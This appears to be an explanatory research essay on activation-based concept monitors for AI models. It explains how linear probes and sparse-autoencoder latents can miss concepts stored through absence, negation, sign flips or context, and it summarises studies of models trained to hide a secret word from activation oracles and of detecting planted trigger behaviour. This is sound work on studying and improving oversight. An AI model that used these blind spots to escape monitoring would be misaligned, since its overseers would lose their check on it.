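# Can a monitor that watches for a concept miss what a model encodes through absence, negation or context?

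## What a concept monitor reads and what it might miss

A concept monitor reads an AI model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, and raises an alarm when a chosen concept appears to be present. The concept might be deception, or a request for help with a cyberattack. The monitor can pick up information that doesn't appear in the model's text, and it adds little computation because the model produces the activations anyway. Most monitors look for a signal that rises when the concept is present. But a network can also carry information in a signal that rises when the concept is missing, in a representation of "not X", or in a signal whose meaning depends on the surrounding text. A monitor built to find the first kind of signal may not detect the others.

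This matters for safety because people tend to take a low score from a monitor as evidence that nothing is wrong, and some systems are built on that inference. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage check for cyber misuse at Google DeepMind. A monitor that uses little compute scores every prompt. A high score flags the prompt, and a low score ends the check, so a harmful prompt that scores low is not examined further. Only prompts with scores in between go to a second language model. In one configuration, about 8% of prompts went to the second model. The work has since informed misuse monitors that run on user-facing versions of Gemini.

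### Activations and probes

A language model judging whether a message contains a threat first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, each token has a running list called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this list as the sum of the token's original numbers and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads the current sum and adds its output to it. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, which makes the residual stream a convenient place to attach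 a monitor.

Finding a concept in that list requires an assumption about how the model stores it. The usual assumption is that the concept corresponds to a direction, and that moving the activation along that direction makes the concept stronger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and it lists counterexamples. It defines a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts the presence or expression of a concept and also affects what the model does about it.

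A linear probe is the standard way to find such a direction. For threats, an engineer collects messages with threats and messages without, runs them all through the model, and saves the residual stream at one layer, often near the middle. Each token has its own list of numbers, so the engineer might average them into a single list h for the whole message. A fitting procedure such as logistic regression then chooses one weight per coordinate, plus a constant b, so that

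score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

comes out high for the threatening messages and low for the others. The weights give the concept direction. The model itself doesn't change. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) gives the common reading of the result: the direction is the one that best separates the concept from its absence, and the score measures how strongly the layer represents the concept. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) uses probes in this spirit to follow concepts as they wax and wane over a growing text, and proposes them for monitoring whether a model is "thinking" about something specific.

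An even simpler method is to average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues used it in 2024 to catch models with a planted behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The example pairs didn't have to involve the behaviour. In one pair, a user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, and the answer is yes in one version and no in the other. The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. MacDiarmid's team explained this by saying that the activations for the two kinds of prompt lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The success is therefore weak evidence that this particular direction represents danger or deceit.

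The engineer's choice of examples *without* the concept also matters a lot. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), a study of models instructed to avoid a concept, takes positive examples from prompts that evoke the concept and negative examples from closely matched prompts that leave it out. Some of the negatives are "hard negatives", which overlap with the concept in meaning but aren't instances of it. A threat probe trained on this kind of set learns to distinguish messages that bring up threats from messages that don't. Unless someone deliberately adds them, the training set has no examples like "I would never hurt you", which mentions harm in order to rule it out. The probe's score for that sentence then depends on how the model happens to store it.

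### A single latent as the detector

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can provide a detector for a concept without being trained to detect it. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at any time. Each latent's value is computed as a weighted sum, much like a probe's score, but common designs set any sum below a cutoff to zero. To monitor for threats, someone finds a latent that is active on threatening messages and watches its value.

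Researchers, or automated pipelines, name a latent afterwards by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. This favours names for things that are present. A latent that drops to zero whenever a threat appears will get its name from whatever activates it, perhaps invoices or thank-you notes. Barez and colleagues describe another hazard, feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has absorbed its direction. For example, a "threat" latent could stay at zero for threats of arson because the SAE has a separate latent for those.

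*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept can be decoded at all and whether a single latent carries it alone. In its tests on laughter, emotion and accent, it checks the first with a probe on the raw residual stream of 896 numbers and the second with a probe on only one of the 16,384 latents. From layer 8 onward, probes on the full set of latents did about as well as probes on the raw stream, so the latents together kept the relevant information, but a monitor that watches only one of them could still miss it.

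### From score to alarm

The operator still has to pick a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. A low threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless messages. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that set off the alarm, and the false-negative rate is the share of threats that don't. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a million harmless messages produce 10,000 alarms, so operators of large services have good reason to set a high threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted error, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on innocent questions about cybersecurity.

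To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen threatening message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 2024 detector for planted behaviour reached more than 0.99. But how informative an AUC is depends on the mix of cases in the test set. If 2% of the harmless messages are denials like "I would never hurt you", a monitor that scores every denial above every real threat but ranks everything else correctly still has an AUC of 0.98.

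A threshold also discards all differences among the scores below it. The operator sees no alert whether the model considered the possibility of a threat and firmly rejected it or threats never came up.

### Five terms for how a concept shows up

The message-screening model could reflect the presence or absence of a threat in several ways, and a single model can use more than one of them.

A *direct feature* is active when the concept is present. A direct feature for threats, for example, has a high activation on "Pay by Friday or the shop burns" and stays near zero on a note about a parcel. Designers of monitors normally hope to find this kind of feature.

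In a *complement code*, something becomes active when the model classifies the concept as not applying. It may be a separate "no threat" feature or the opposite end of a single axis, where threats push a value up and reassurances push it below zero. "I would never hurt you" could activate either version. An alarm that watches only the threat feature can't detect a separate "no threat" feature, but a probe already computes a score along an axis and could report both ends.

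*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers, defines *encoded absence* causally. A unit encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of a given input, if adding the concept to that input lowers the unit's activation. The paper compares this to a doctor noting that a patient lacks a symptom. It also shows how a network can build such a unit by combining a negative connection from whatever detects the concept with positive input from something else. In the message example, suppose a unit adds 1 for a customer complaint and subtracts 1 for a threat. A plain complaint gives 1 and a complaint with a threat gives 0, so a high value means a complaint without a threat. A threat alone gives −1, but many networks then replace negative values with zero, which is also the value for a message about the weather. Hesse and colleagues point out that methods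 that examine activations only after this step can't distinguish a concept that inhibits the unit from one that has no effect on it.

A separate "no threat" feature will often encode absence in this sense too, since adding a threat should lower its activation. The complaint unit shows why the two terms should be distinguished. It responds mainly to complaints, and nobody looking at its strongest examples would say it represents a judgment about threats.

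*Suppression* means lowering a concept's representation or keeping the concept out of the output. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some model components clear information from the residual stream by reading it and writing its negative back. An instruction can also cause suppression, as when someone asks the model to summarise the message and leave out the threat. The summary may then be harmless while the activations still represent the threat, or the instruction may have weakened the internal representation as well.

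A *context-conditional feature* changes its meaning, sign or direction with the rest of the input. "See you Friday" is an appointment between colleagues but a threat after a week of extortion messages. A feature for "names a day to meet" could therefore count towards harmlessness in the first conversation and towards danger in the second. Or the model might store threats in video-game chat along a different direction from threats in debt collection, so a probe trained on debt collection would read the wrong direction in game chat. In the definition that Barez and colleagues use, a concept should stay the same across contexts, even if recognising it takes context, as with the two meanings of "bank". However, the activations that carry the concept may change with context.

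### The origin of "complement coding"

The term "complement code" is not standard in work on probes. It comes from a family of networks that sort unlabeled inputs into categories, opening a new category when no existing one matches closely enough. *Fuzzy ART* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen, 1991) introduced a version for inputs with values between 0 and 1, with an optional preprocessing step called *complement coding* that pairs each input a with 1 − a. For example, a message that scores 0.9 for threat and 0.2 for politeness enters the network as (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8).

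Complement coding was meant to give every input the same total size, so the four numbers always add up to 2, whatever the message. In these networks, learning can only lower a category's weights. Without a fixed total, the weights can drift towards zero, the old categories stop matching, and the network keeps opening new ones. In a simulation on random points in a square, the network with complement coding covered the whole square with eight categories. Categories kept multiplying when the network saw the same sequence of points without complement coding.

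The doubled input has a second effect that bears more directly on monitors. In Carpenter and colleagues' Fuzzy ART, the first half of a category's stored pattern records features that must be present, and the second half records features that must be absent. A feature that only sometimes appears ends up with low weights in both halves. The two halves thus distinguish "must be absent" from "doesn't matter", which a single number near zero cannot do. The analogy with language models ends there, because Fuzzy ART computes 1 − a exactly, whereas a language model learns its features. Nothing forces its "no threat" feature to mirror its "threat" feature. Both could be low for a recipe, and both could be high for a message the model can't clearly classify.

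### Three failures that look alike

When a monitor stays quiet about a real threat, there are three quite different things that could have gone wrong.

The information a monitor needs may not be in the model. If a threat depends on a family nickname that only the recipient would understand, the model may never represent the threat, and no detector reading its activations could recover it. Such an absence is hard to establish from outside, because a failed search shows only that one method found nothing. Barez and colleagues point out that when an SAE analysis suggests a model lacks a feature, the model may still have representations that could steer it towards the behaviour in question.

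A monitor can also fail to read information that is present in the model. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of a language model, Qwen3-8B, to use a secret word internally without saying it. They then tried to recover the word with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For copies trained only on the secret-word task and willing to give hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the exact word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for an oracle trained on a copy hiding a different word, and 35% for one trained on a copy hiding the same word. Training an oracle on its target made it less accurate, even though linear probes could still decode the word inside the oracle. The accuracy gap between oracles was smaller for copies trained to refuse all questions about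 the secret.

Bersia and Gaintseva also qualify their own probe results. Their probes identified the word almost perfectly in the secret-keeping copies, but examples from the same copies appeared in both the training and the test data. The probes may partly have learned to recognise each copy by its general signature. This is a reason not to treat high probe accuracy as proof that a probe has found the concept.

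The last possibility is that the monitor picks up a real signal but its builders misinterpret it. One problem listed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. For example, a threat probe may have learned to respond to angry language. It would then flag a furious but harmless complaint and miss a polite mention of which school the recipient's children attend. The complaint unit can be misread too. Its value falls when a threat appears, so an operator who relies on the label "complaint" may conclude that the customer has calmed down.

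## Which codes a probe can read in theory and in small networks

Whether a linear probe's weighted sum can pick out a concept depends on where the model places examples with and without the concept. Toy cases with one, two or three coordinates are enough to show which arrangements a probe can read. They leave out noise and the other information in real activations, so they show what can happen but not how often.

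### One axis with two ends

Suppose a model writes +1 along some direction for a threat, −1 when it has ruled out a threat, as with "I would never hurt you", and 0 for a message about the weather. This is a complement code, and a probe with a weight of 1 returns the same three numbers. The operator can raise an alarm above 0.5 and count everything below −0.5 as a threat the model has ruled out. If the signs were reversed, a probe trained on that model would learn a weight of −1. Hesse and colleagues point out that a unit could use either arrangement if the function applied to its output keeps negative values, as tanh does.

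Many networks instead apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The −1 for a rejected threat then becomes 0, the same value as for a weather report. Most SAE latents can't be negative either, although some designs allow it.

Even without a ReLU, a linear probe cannot use a single threshold to separate the middle of the axis from both ends. Suppose the operator wants to know whether a message mentions threats at all. Messages that do are at +1 or −1, and all others are at 0. The square of the coordinate separates the two groups, since it is 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle, but a linear probe cannot compute the square.

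### A concept stored in the middle

The classifier in *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a public challenge from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, stores a concept in this way. An existing sentence encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers. A small network with ReLU layers then predicts eight yes/no features, including whether the text mentions a food, a country or a person. The puzzle concerns the 64 outputs of the network's second hidden layer.

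Linear probes on those numbers reach an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven of the features. The AUC for "country" is 0.487, about the same as guessing, although the classifier gets country right about 96% of the time. A small neural network used as a probe, which can draw curved boundaries, reaches 0.987 for "country".

The information about "country" is on the axis for "food". Texts that mention food are on the positive side and texts that don't are on the negative side. Texts that mention a country are close to zero, and the rest are further out in both directions. "Country" is not just a logical combination of two other features, because the best of 63 such combinations agreed with the country label only 51.2% of the time.

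In round numbers, texts with food might be at +0.5 on the food axis if they also have a country and at +2 if they don't, while texts without food might be at −0.5 and −2. The average position is then 0 both with and without a country, so the difference between the averages is 0. The squared positions are 0.25 with a country and 4 without, which are easy to tell apart. In the actual network, the squared position distinguishes texts with a country from those without one with an AUC of 0.976. Food and country were almost perfectly independent in the test texts, so a correlation between them can't explain this result.

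A fuller analysis found a two-dimensional version of the same pattern. In one plane, the direction from the centre encodes food and sentiment, while the distance from the centre encodes country. The network uses that distance. Moving texts without a country towards the centre made the classifier answer "country" in 82.1% of cases, and moving texts with a country outwards removed that answer in 99.2%. The other seven answers changed in at most 1.2% of cases.

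How much this matters for monitors depends on how the network was trained, which BlueDot didn't explain. BlueDot made the nonlinear feature the premise of the puzzle, and told entrants that most networks represent features linearly and this one doesn't. One entrant suspected that the network had been trained to defeat a linear probe at exactly that layer. The classifier therefore shows that a network can rely on a concept that no linear probe finds, but we can't infer from it how often ordinary training produces such a network.

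The blind spot was also very local, since a linear probe placed slightly earlier or later would have found the concept. Just before the ReLU, 53 of the 64 units had negative values for nearly every text, and a linear classifier could read country from them with 98.1% accuracy. The ReLU set those values to zero, which deleted the linear copy. The next layer turned the distance back into a linear signal. A transformer's residual stream doesn't pass through a ReLU, so this kind of deletion doesn't affect a monitor attached there.

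### Two features that can't go below zero

A model could also represent "threat" and "no threat" as two separate features, neither of which can be negative. A threat gives (1, 0), a message that the model judges harmless gives (0, 1), and a weather report gives (0, 0). A monitor that watches only the first feature reads 0 for both the message judged harmless and the weather report, so it can't tell them apart.

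Whether a probe that can read both features does better depends on its training examples, even when the model is the same. One method computes the probe's weights by subtracting the average of the negative examples from the average of the positive ones. With threats as positives and weather reports as negatives, the weights are (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 0), so the probe ignores the second feature. With explicit denials as negatives instead, the weights are (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), so the probe uses both.

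| State of the model | Activation | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat present | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Threat judged absent | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Threats not considered | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Both features active | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The weights (1, −1) separate the first three states, but they have two drawbacks. The first is that a threshold halfway between the two training groups would be 0, which is also the weather reports' score. A little noise would make half of the weather reports set off the alarm, and this problem wouldn't show up in the training data, which contained no weather reports. A threshold of 0.5 solves this.

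The last row shows the other drawback. "I would never hurt you, but my brother might" contains both a denial and a threat, and could activate both features. If it does, the two contributions cancel, and the message scores the same as a weather report. The cruder probe with weights (1, 0) still detects the threat. For someone who wants to know about both threats and denials, two separate scores are more useful than their difference.

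It is often acceptable for a threat alarm to give rejected threats and weather reports the same score, since neither calls for action. The code causes more trouble when the dangerous state is itself an absence. Suppose a monitor watches a "consent" feature to flag payments made without the customer's consent. The feature is at zero both when the model has inferred that the customer refused and when the conversation has nothing to do with payments. An alarm on low values would go off constantly and an alarm on high values would flag the harmless cases, so the monitor needs the "no consent" feature.

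### A unit that is active when the concept is missing

Hesse and colleagues prove that ordinary networks can encode absence by constructing a unit of the same kind as the complaint unit in the previous section. They assume that every unit in one layer responds to the presence of something. (If one of them already encoded an absence, there would be nothing left to prove.) With a positive input from the unit for complaints, a, and a negative one from the unit for threats, b, a unit in the next layer computes

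output = ReLU(a − b).

The definition of encoded absence applies to one input at a time, so the result can differ between inputs. Adding a threat to a complaint lowers the output, but adding one to a weather report leaves it at 0, so the output doesn't encode the threat's absence in the weather report. The sum before the ReLU does encode it, because adding the threat lowers that sum from 0 to −1.

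The positive input can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or a constant. With a constant of 1, the unit computes ReLU(1 − b), which is active on every message without a threat, including weather reports. Such a unit records only that no threat turned up, whereas a complement code would record that the model considered the possibility of a threat and rejected it.

Networks that rescale their activations can encode a concept's absence without any negative weight. The concept can excite all units but one, and the rescaling then shrinks that one. For example, if four units each have a value of 1 and the network divides each by their total, each becomes 0.25. If a threat adds 1 to three of them, the total is 7, and the fourth unit drops to about 0.14 although nothing inhibited it directly.

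Suppose a probe reads only the output of ReLU(a − b) and is trained entirely on complaints. In that data, a low value always means a threat, so the probe looks perfect. But the value is also 0 for a weather report, so the probe raises a false alarm. Letting the probe read a as well removes these false alarms, because a − ReLU(a − b) is 1 for a complaint with a threat and 0 for everything else. However, a threat outside a complaint still gives 0 for both a and ReLU(a − b), just as a weather report does, so even a nonlinear probe could not detect that threat from these two numbers.

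An absence unit built this way depends on a unit in the previous layer that is active when the threat is present. A monitor could read that earlier unit directly, and in a transformer the residual stream can also carry its signal to later layers. A monitor therefore misses the signal only if it reads the wrong part of the network.

Small networks can learn this arrangement in training. Hesse and colleagues trained a two-layer network to sort images of scattered coloured pixels by whether one of the pixels was green. Its "no green" output learned a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue, and a negative weight from the channel that responded to green, as in the proof. The "green" output also learned a negative weight from the red-and-blue channel, although those colours carried no information about the answer. A unit can therefore encode an absence that is irrelevant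 to the task. Training a network this small didn't always succeed, and these results come from the best of five runs.

### A sign that depends on the context

In the codes so far, a concept always moves a given coordinate in the same direction. Suppose instead that threats raise a coordinate in debt letters and lower it in video-game chat. Let c be +1 for a threat and −1 for a harmless message, let k be +1 for a debt letter and −1 for game chat, and let the activation be (ck, k). An engineer who trains a probe only on debt letters, by subtracting the average harmless activation from the average threat activation, gets (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0). Rescaled to (1, 0), the probe outputs the first coordinate and ignores the second.

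| Message | Activation (ck, k) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat in a debt letter | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Harmless debt letter | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Threat in game chat | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| Harmless game chat | (1, −1) | 1 |

The probe is right about every debt letter and wrong about every game message. It would score an AUC of 1 on new debt letters, so an ordinary test on held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem.

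Adding game chat to the training data doesn't produce a good linear probe either, but it does make the failure visible. If the four cases are equally common, the average activation is (0, 0) for both threats and harmless messages. Every choice of weights then gives an AUC of exactly 0.5, because the two threats have opposite scores and so do the two harmless messages.

The information is easy to recover by multiplying the two coordinates, which gives ck × k = c because k² is always 1. A separate probe for each context, selected by the second coordinate, would also work.

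### Combinations that a model stores alongside the concept

Most models probably don't flip a concept's sign this cleanly, but they might store c, k and the combination ck. The combination carries the same information as the XOR of the two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. If a model stores only c and k, no linear probe can read their XOR, for the same reason the probe failed on (ck, k). When a linear probe does succeed, the model must have computed something beyond c and k.

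Experiments in 2024 showed that linear probes can read even combinations of features with no obvious use from Llama 2 13B, an open language model from Meta. The inputs were affirmative and negated statements about where cities are, each introduced by "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes on the residual stream at layer 14 could tell whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*" was true, which is the XOR of the two features. They still could after a correction removed the average difference between negated and affirmative statements, although a linear probe could then no longer detect "not" by itself. For every pair of features in these experiments, probes read the XOR with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. In a test with another model and product reviews, probes were at least 90% accurate for the separate features but no more than 75% accurate for their XOR.

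To see why this worries people who build probes, suppose the activation is (c, ck, k) and the probe is again trained on debt letters, where k is always 1. In training, c and ck are then identical, so the method of averages gives them equal weights. The score is c + ck = 2c for a debt letter, but c − c = 0 for game chat, whatever the message contains.

This can happen whenever the context is constant in the training data and different in use, even if it isn't correlated with threats. The context could be language, subject or writing style, and an engineer can't vary every feature that a model might combine with the concept. If models stored all such combinations as strongly as the features themselves, linear probes should drop to chance accuracy after almost any change of data.

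Probes' accuracy tends to decline gradually as the data becomes less like their training data. In experiments on Llama 2 13B, a truth probe trained only on "Alice:" examples worked well on "Bob:" examples, although transfer from affirmative to negated statements was worse.

The main reply is that basic features are more *salient* than their combinations, meaning that activations vary more along their directions. Suppose the model encodes c with strength s and the combination ck with strength 1, so that the activation is (sc, ck, k). The averages then give the first two coordinates weights proportional to s and 1, and the score is (s² + 1)c on debt letters and (s² − 1)c on game chat. At s = 3 these are 10c and 8c, so the probe keeps 80% of its margin in the new context. At s = 1 the margin in game chat is zero. Below 1 the probe gets every game message wrong, and s = 0 is the code with the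 flipped sign.

The variation in Llama's activations fits this reply. The presence of "not" lined up with the direction of greatest variation, and "Alice" with the direction of third greatest. Their XOR became visible only from the sixth direction onwards. But the reply is weaker for some fitting methods. The method of averages weights a coordinate by the size of the gap between the two groups, while a method that also adjusts for noise can give a large weight to a small signal if it has little noise.

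It isn't settled why the combinations exist. They may be a by-product of computing features a little differently in different contexts. If the model writes c as (c, 0.1c) in debt letters and (c, −0.1c) in game chat, the second coordinate is 0.1ck, and a probe can read the XOR from it. A threat probe trained on debt letters would still work almost equally well in both contexts, with scores of 1.01c in debt letters and 0.99c in game chat. Or models may compute many combinations early on because some of them could be useful later. Chance alone doesn't seem to explain the combinations in Llama. A simulation with small random networks did produce readable XORs, but a test on a copy of Llama with shuffled weights didn't support that explanation.

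The size of a model's activations also limits how many combinations it can hold. By a theorem about matrices, an activation needs at least about 2^(n/2) coordinates for linear probes to read every XOR of n independent features, including XORs of three or more features. Activations in Llama 2 13B have 5,120 coordinates, which is enough for at most 24 features. The claim that models store every combination must therefore be false, but they could still store many of the combinations of two features.

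### Stored linearly but not readable linearly

A linear probe can fail to detect a concept even if the model adds it to the activation in the same way every time. Suppose a model uses one coordinate for two concepts, adding 1 for a threat and 2 for a complaint. A message with neither gives 0, a threat alone gives 1, a complaint alone gives 2, and a message with both gives 3, so the value shows exactly which of the two a message contains. A threshold of 1.5 separates the complaints from the other messages, but no threshold separates the threats, which are at 1 and 3. A threshold of 0.5 also flags every complaint made without a threat, and a threshold of 2.5 misses every threat made without a complaint.

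Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make this distinction precise. In a *linear representation*, each feature has a fixed vector, and the activation is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. *Linear accessibility* also requires that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can recover each feature's value to within some small error. Researchers have often treated the two properties as the same. Steering a model by adding a vector relies on linear representation, whereas a linear probe needs linear accessibility.

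A falling probe score doesn't prove that the model has judged anything to be absent, because models store more features than they have coordinates, which researchers call superposition. The features' vectors then can't all be at right angles, so a probe for one feature also picks up some of the others, which Garg and colleagues call interference. Interference can raise or lower the probe's score, and it adds up when several features are active together. A real threat could therefore score below the threshold because the message also activates a few unrelated features that happen to lower the score. Hesse and colleagues extend their definition of encoded absence from single units to directions, and by that definition the probe's direction would encode the absence of those unrelated features.

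The weights of a probe can be misread in the same way. Let the vector for threats be (1, 0) and the vector for complaints (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) correctly gives 1 for a threat, 0 for a complaint and 1 for both together. Its negative weight only cancels the effect of complaints. A probe learned the same weights from a model with a separate "no threat" feature, so an engineer can't tell from the weights alone which code a model uses. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's vector and the best probe for it can be almost at right angles. They become nearly the same only if the lengths of both are restricted.

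The main theorem concerns how many coordinates an activation needs for all of a model's features to be recoverable. If the model has m features and at most k are active at once, this number grows roughly as k log(m/k) when any decoding method is allowed, but roughly as k² when the probes must be linear. At some sizes in between, the activation determines every feature but linear probes can't read them all.

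Adding a constant and a ReLU to the probe doesn't help much, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two scores. If a threshold on the ReLU's output separates the cases, some threshold on the original sum does too. The encoder of a typical SAE has the same form and the same limit.

This is less discouraging for monitors than it may seem, because even with linear probes, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. The theorem also concerns reading *all* the features, while a monitor usually needs only one, and a model can keep that one readable by making others harder to read. With the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, complaints were easy to detect and only threats were not. The theorem doesn't predict which concepts a real model will keep readable.

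Nonlinear methods that estimate all the active features together can in principle do better. Sparse coding, for example, searches separately for each input for the smallest set of features that would explain its activation. An SAE replaces that search with a single fixed calculation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this shortcut reduces accuracy at every training-set size tested, and that SAEs fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. But in the paper's tests, which included activations from two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, learning the right feature vectors was a harder problem than searching through them. If the learned set has no accurate vector for threats, a better search still can't detect a threat.

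## What image classifiers do with missing concepts

The absence units described so far came from examples worked out on paper and from a two-layer network. Image classifiers can show whether ordinary training also produces them, because researchers can paste a concept into a photograph and measure how each unit responds. Hesse and colleagues did this with standard classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They began with smaller networks whose wiring they knew, so they could check each explanation against it.

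### Explanations that show only what is there

Researchers usually explain a unit in an image classifier in one of two ways. An *attribution method* scores each pixel in an image by how much it raised or lowered the unit's activation. *Feature visualisation* looks for the images, or parts of images, that activate the unit most strongly. Both tend to miss an encoded absence. If a unit is active partly because an image contains no spaniel's snout, an attribution method has no snout to highlight, and the images that activate the unit most strongly won't contain one either.

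Hesse and colleagues show this on a hand-built motion detector modelled on a circuit in fruit flies. The circuit lets a fly distinguish an approaching predator, which produces motion in several directions at once as it grows larger in the fly's view, from something moving in one direction. The artificial version receives two consecutive video frames. One channel in its first layer detects left-to-right motion and another detects right-to-left motion. One output subtracts the right-to-left signal from the left-to-right signal, and the other averages the two. If each channel gives 1 for motion in its own direction, left-to-right motion produces 1 on the subtracting output and 0.5 on the averaging output, while motion in both directions produces 0 and 1.

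The test used Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that gradually changes a blank image into the real one and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. Integrated Gradients and the most strongly activating patches both explained the averaging output correctly. For the subtracting output, both methods showed only left-to-right motion. Someone who relied on them would mistake this output for a plain detector of left-to-right motion and couldn't explain why it drops to zero when things move both ways.

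The same thing happened with the green-pixel network from the previous section. Green inhibits its "no green" output, but the standard methods highlighted only red and blue pixels. Hesse and colleagues also tried a counterfactual method, which looks for the patch that changes the answer when swapped between two images. It picked out the green pixel, but it would do so whether the network used the presence of green as evidence for one answer, its absence as evidence for the other, or both.

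### Looking for what lowers a unit

Small changes to the standard methods fix this. *Non-target attribution* explains an output using images from other classes. To find what counts against "Irish setter", a researcher runs photographs of other things through the classifier and computes each pixel's effect on the "Irish setter" output. A photograph of a Sussex spaniel contains a spaniel's snout, which gets a negative score if it lowers that output.

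*Feature visualisation by minimisation* searches for the inputs that give a unit its lowest value. For the ImageNet classifiers, Hesse and colleagues slid a 48-by-48-pixel window over images in steps of 16 pixels and kept the eight patches that gave each channel its lowest values. They measured each channel before its ReLU because the ReLU would have set negative values to zero.

In the motion detector, both methods found that right-to-left motion lowers the subtracting output. The lowest value they found for the averaging output was 0, which is correct because nothing inhibits that output. In the green-pixel network, both methods found the green pixel.

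Attribution scores can be noisy, so a negative attribution doesn't prove that adding the concept would lower the unit's output. Hesse and colleagues therefore tested this directly by adding a green pixel to images without one, which lowered the average "no green" output from 0.22 to −0.11.

Non-target attribution takes a lot of compute when there are many classes, since each of the 1,000 ImageNet outputs would need attributions on images from the other 999 classes. Using minimisation first reduces the compute, because attributions are then needed only on the images that the lowest patches came from. In a trial with ten such images per channel, the average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for random images. The high figure for random images shows that much of the score can come from noise or other inhibiting content.

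### Pasting patches into photographs

The main experiment covered the last layer before the final decision in three classifiers. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. A channel is one filter's outputs across all positions. ViT-B/16 is a transformer that splits an image into small squares and turns each one into a token.

For each channel, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patch covers less than 5% of a standard 224-by-224 input. Any pasted patch hides part of the image and adds unnatural edges, so they also tried random patches as a control. The table gives the average activation in each case. Activation scales differ between the three classifiers, so figures are comparable only within a row.

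| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch | Most-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the convolutional networks, a random patch reduced the activation by about a tenth. The least-activating patches reduced it by about two thirds in VGG19 and more than four fifths in ResNet-50. The effect grew with patch size. The VGG19 average fell only to 2.14 with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, but to −0.38 with patches of 64 by 64.

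The evidence is weakest for ViT-B/16, the classifier whose design is closest to a language model's. The effect was small. The least-activating patches lowered the average by 0.10, and random patches alone lowered it by 0.04. The model's final classification depends on an extra token called CLS, which barely reacted to the patches. Hesse and colleagues therefore used the lowest value among all the tokens in each image, to pick up suppression wherever it occurred.

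Compared with random patches, the least-activating patches caused statistically significant suppression in all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in ViT-B/16. Suppression also appeared in earlier parts of ResNet-50, although its size varied. In the first of the network's four blocks, average activation fell from 0.07 with random patches to 0.02 with the least-activating ones. The drop was proportionally much smaller in the two middle blocks, from 0.45 to 0.38 and from 0.24 to 0.18. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the middle layers mainly build features from things that are present, but they didn't test this.

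They propose that the suppression helps separate similar classes. They looked at ResNet-50 channels that contribute strongly to a particular class and found that the patches that lowered these channels often came from related classes. For example, a channel important for Border Collies had low values on parts of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. If a Border Collie's snout is partly hidden, the lack of anything typical of a Leonberger could still help the classifier recognize it.

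This part of the evidence is thin. The paper illustrates the pattern with three channels, each shown with three patches hand-picked from the eight lowest because they looked alike. The full sets for two of the channels were more mixed. As a check, Hesse and colleagues had ResNet-50 classify the patches, and for each channel it assigned at least one to a related class, such as German shepherd or squirrel monkey. This makes it less likely that the patches are meaningless to the network, but it doesn't show how many channels follow the pattern.

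Hesse and colleagues tested whether lowering one channel's activation changes the classifier's answer. They took photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the most important channel for each, and pasted that channel's eight least-activating patches around the border. The answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches.

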